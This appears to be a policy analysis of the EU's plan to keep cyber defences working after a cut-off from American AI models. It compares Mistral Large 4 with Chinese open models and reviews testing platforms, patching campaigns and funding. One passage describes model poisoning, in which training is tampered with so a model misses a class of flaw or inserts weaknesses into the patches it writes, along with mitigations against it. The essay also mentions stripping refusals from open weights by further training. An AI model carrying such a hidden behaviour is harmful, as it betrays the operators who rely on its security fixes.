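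The preview scored 38 on Artificial Analysis's general index. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that this made it the best model from outside the United States and China, but put it behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Mistral then trained it for three more weeks, mainly on coding and defensive security. When it released the weights, Mistral also published blind code comparisons in which graders preferred Large 4 to three leading Chinese models, but preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78% of cases.

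Mistral also claims that the model leads open-weight benchmarks in defensive security, but the DeepSeek and Xiaomi models score higher on Mistral's own chart of the Cyber Index. In BB Arena, the model succeeded on only three of 100 systems. That low score matters less for a company checking its own software, because the company has the source code, which models tested in BB Arena are not given.

Large 4 refused about 97% of malicious security requests in Mistral's tests, the highest rate among the open models tested. These refusals are useful against a careless employee but offer little protection against a criminal, since anyone with the weights can often remove the refusals with further training.

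Large 4 is therefore a reasonable fallback for a European bank. Its developer is subject to EU law, and neither the US nor the Chinese government can withdraw the bank's copy. But it performs somewhat worse than the best Chinese models and probably much worse than Mythos.

### Relying on Chinese models

In its Action Plan, the European Commission advises organisations to use "the full range of AI models and in particular those that are open source". Most of the best open-source models are Chinese, which the Commission does not mention. It also warns that adopting AI for cybersecurity must not create new strategic dependencies.

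Once downloaded, a Chinese model is as safe from a cut-off by Beijing as from one by Washington, but Chinese companies could stop publishing the weights of newer versions. European users would then be left with an ageing model, and Large 4 might be the best open replacement.

The more serious worry is tampering. The Commission lists "data and model poisoning" among the risks that organisations must assess. Someone who tampers with a model's training might get it to overlook one kind of flaw, or to write a repair that contains a new weakness. Nobody can find this by reading through a trillion parameters, and a test of how many flaws the model finds would probably miss it. It could happen to a model from any country, but a grid operator has more reason to fear it from a developer that a rival government can pressure. The operator can reduce the risk by keeping the model on an isolated computer,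 having a person review every patch and checking the same code with a second model from somewhere else.

CAISI found that an older Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. This matters for a newsroom or a school, but it is little help in predicting whether the model will notice a security flaw such as a missing password check.

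Western evaluators also worry about weak safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the UK AISI / CAISI tests. This is a reason to expect more attacks, but not for defenders to avoid the model, because a model that seldom refuses legitimate work is convenient for a security team.

### The testing platform and the evaluation capacity

An organisation that wants to replace Mythos 5 needs to know which model comes closest to it on the kind of system the organisation runs. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, plan a secure platform where public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure can test models. They would run the tests on a cyber range, a simulated copy of a network, so that a mistake could not disrupt real services. The Commission wants to adapt existing ranges, some of them pledged by industry,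 and to build new ones only for sectors that have none.

The platform will not provide access to any closed model, so participants will bring their own access keys, the codes that let a customer use a provider's model, and pay their own costs. A Dutch port could try Mythos 5 there only if Anthropic had approved it. On 12 June an approved port's key would have stopped working on the platform and everywhere else.

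Participants need nobody's permission to test open models, and the platform could be very useful for this. ENISA could compare Large 4 with three or four Chinese models on a simulated power grid and publish the ranking, which would spare hundreds of small operators the same work. The Commission has so far promised only that ENISA will aggregate the outcomes and that companies contributing test environments may receive some of them. The European Commission's *New EU plan to address the risks and opportunities of advanced AI* (2026) says the platform should bring know-how to operators in critical sectors, which suggests wider sharing.

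Staff at the evaluation body due in 2027 will instead examine whether a model could cause serious, large-scale harm and whether the provider's safeguards work, mainly to support enforcement of the AI Act. Most of the leading independent evaluators are based outside the EU, and the European Commission wants some of that expertise within it. The new body will not certify models or pass them on to European users, but it could give Europe earlier warning. When a Chinese company publishes the weights of a strong new model, European evaluators could download them and measure what attackers have gained.

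### Repairing open-source software

Europe would also be less exposed to a cut-off if its software had fewer flaws. The Commission starts with open-source components because nearly all software contains them. ENISA will draw up a preliminary list of the components most important to critical infrastructure, then pilot a campaign that matches projects with sponsors. Sponsors such as member states, manufacturers or power companies could lend projects skilled people or AI tools. ENISA will also compile a catalogue of AI services that help with patching.

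Industry was already coordinating open source bug fixes before the Commission presented its plan. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) describes Athena, a group of about two dozen companies led by the security firm Chainguard. Athena merges duplicate reports and sends them to maintainers in batches. By late June, it had processed more than 20,000 findings and developed over 2,000 patches for 500 projects. The Linux Foundation has started a similar coalition, Akrites, with a shared incident response team.

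*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. A sponsor that lends a project an AI scanner but nobody to check its output would leave the maintainers worse off. The Commission asks sponsors to work closely with maintainers, but the scheme is voluntary and the plan sets no budget for it, so its size will depend on how many sponsors come forward.

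Even a perfect campaign would not speed up the slowest step, which is installing the patches. Zorz (2026), in *EU cyber scores look healthy*, reports an ENISA finding that 45% of surveyed IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems. If a hospital's supplier takes months to install a fix for an open-source library, the hospital stays vulnerable in the meantime, however quickly the maintainers wrote the fix.

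The EU Grand Challenge on AI-assisted vulnerability remediation comes closer to addressing that problem. The Commission wants companies, researchers and infrastructure operators to develop an AI system that assists security teams throughout the repair process, and to test it in realistic conditions. The plan does not require the system to run on an open or European model. If the winning system relied on a model hosted by an American provider, losing access to that model would disable the system too. The Commission could prevent this by adding one line to the competition's rules.

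The testing platform, the repair pilot and this Grand Challenge are all due in the last quarter of 2026, so none was late at the beginning of December. It is unclear how far ENISA and the Commission had got with each. Mistral's release of Large 4, which was not one of the plan's nine actions, had certainly improved Europe's fallback by then.

### EUROPA and the computing power for it

The Commission has also run a separate Frontier AI Grand Challenge. The winning consortium, EUROPA, is to build an open-source frontier model covering all 24 official EU languages. It receives computing time on the supercomputers of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme. If EUROPA succeeds, Europeans will be able to download the model and keep it. The Action Plan gives no completion date or required level of performance, so nobody can yet plan on having the model for the next cut-off.

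On a smaller scale, the Commission is also paying for a network of research laboratories working on frontier AI and preparing a joint initiative with France and Germany to attract researchers and start new companies.

AI Factories, which are EU-backed computing centres for AI, could help sooner. The Commission and the member states "will aim to make available" some of the centres' capacity for testing, training and running models for cyber defence. The hospital that cannot afford the hardware for Large 4 could then run the model on European public computers instead of renting from Amazon. But the Commission and the member states have promised only to aim for this. A research centre that lends out its machines for a few weeks at a time would also have to change how it works, because a hospital needs its defences running every night.

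The Commission's longer-term answer is the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, part of the Tech Sovereignty Package of 3 June. It would expand Europe's data centres, prioritise frontier AI projects and give them some of the EU's computing resources alongside those of the member states. The Parliament and the member states must adopt it before it can take effect.

### What the promised money covers

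In the plan, the European Commission says building sovereign frontier AI will need "hundreds of billions of euro", which public budgets can only partly cover. It names two much smaller sums, neither for building a frontier model.

The first €200 million is for research and development on AI for cybersecurity and on the security of AI itself. The EU is providing it through its Horizon Europe and Digital Europe programmes by the end of the current long-term budget in 2027. Part of it will fund three large projects on detecting attacks and automating repairs, due to start at the end of 2026. The other €100 million is for the European Innovation Council Fund to invest in defence technology companies, and only part of it will go to cyber and AI companies.

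The Record compared these figures with the roughly $125 billion that Meta alone was expected to spend on data centres and other capital investment in 2026. At that rate, Meta would spend the two European sums combined, about $342 million, in a day. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also spending heavily on data centres.

The comparison is a little unfair because the American companies are building data centres that they will use and rent out for years, while the €300 million is mostly for research and young companies and excludes EU spending on supercomputers. But a fairer count would not close the gap, since 300 million is 0.15% of 200 billion, the lowest amount that "hundreds of billions" can mean.

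The Commission hopes that private investors will provide most of the rest. It is consulting the member states and the European Investment Bank Group on a fund that would buy large stakes in technology companies and encourage private investors to invest alongside it. The fund would also invest in clean energy and biotechnology, and perhaps in defence. The plan does not give the fund's size. Even if every public euro attracted four private ones, which would be a good result, an investment of €200 billion would need €40 billion of public money, 200 times the research sum in the plan.

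The Commission argues that not building frontier AI may cost Europe even more than building it, and that the cost will grow each year as the gap widens. This may be true, but the Commission gives no estimate. Europe would need hundreds of billions to match the best American models, but not to have a fallback if it is cut off from them. Mistral built Large 4 for far less. The larger spending therefore has to be justified by its benefits to the whole economy and to defence.

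### Whether the dependence would only move

Aura Salla, the Finnish MEP who had called for European technology after the June order, told the Parliament in July that Europe depended more on foreign infrastructure than on foreign models. Bertuzzi also quotes her as saying that Europe has strong AI research but "too few companies operating at this frontier". Her argument implies that the US could still cut off a European model if it ran on American chips in an American company's data centre.

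Commission figures cited by The Record support her view. European providers hold about 15% of Europe's cloud market, down from roughly 29% in 2017, and three companies from outside the EU hold more than 70%. Although Large 4 was trained in Europe, American companies still design most of the chips that run large AI models.

But the speed of a cut-off matters as much as who can order it. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours. An American cloud company could probably close a European customer's account almost as fast, so a bank that runs Large 4 only on Amazon's servers has gained little protection. A US ban on chip exports would take effect more slowly, because chips already in European data centres would keep working. Their owners would lose new deliveries and, in time, spare parts and software updates. That would leave months or years to find another supplier or to negotiate, and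 Europe's own place in the chip industry would help in negotiations.

That reply works for running a model, but much less well for training one. A developer that wants to keep up with the frontier needs many thousands of new chips every year, so an export ban would stop it from catching up even if its existing models kept running. Salla is therefore right about EUROPA and any other attempt to match the American companies. But a good open model on computers that Europeans own and run would be enough for a hospital or a grid operator that wants its defences to survive a cut-off. The plan would provide those computers by offering time at the AI Factories, the only action for which the Commission set no deadline.
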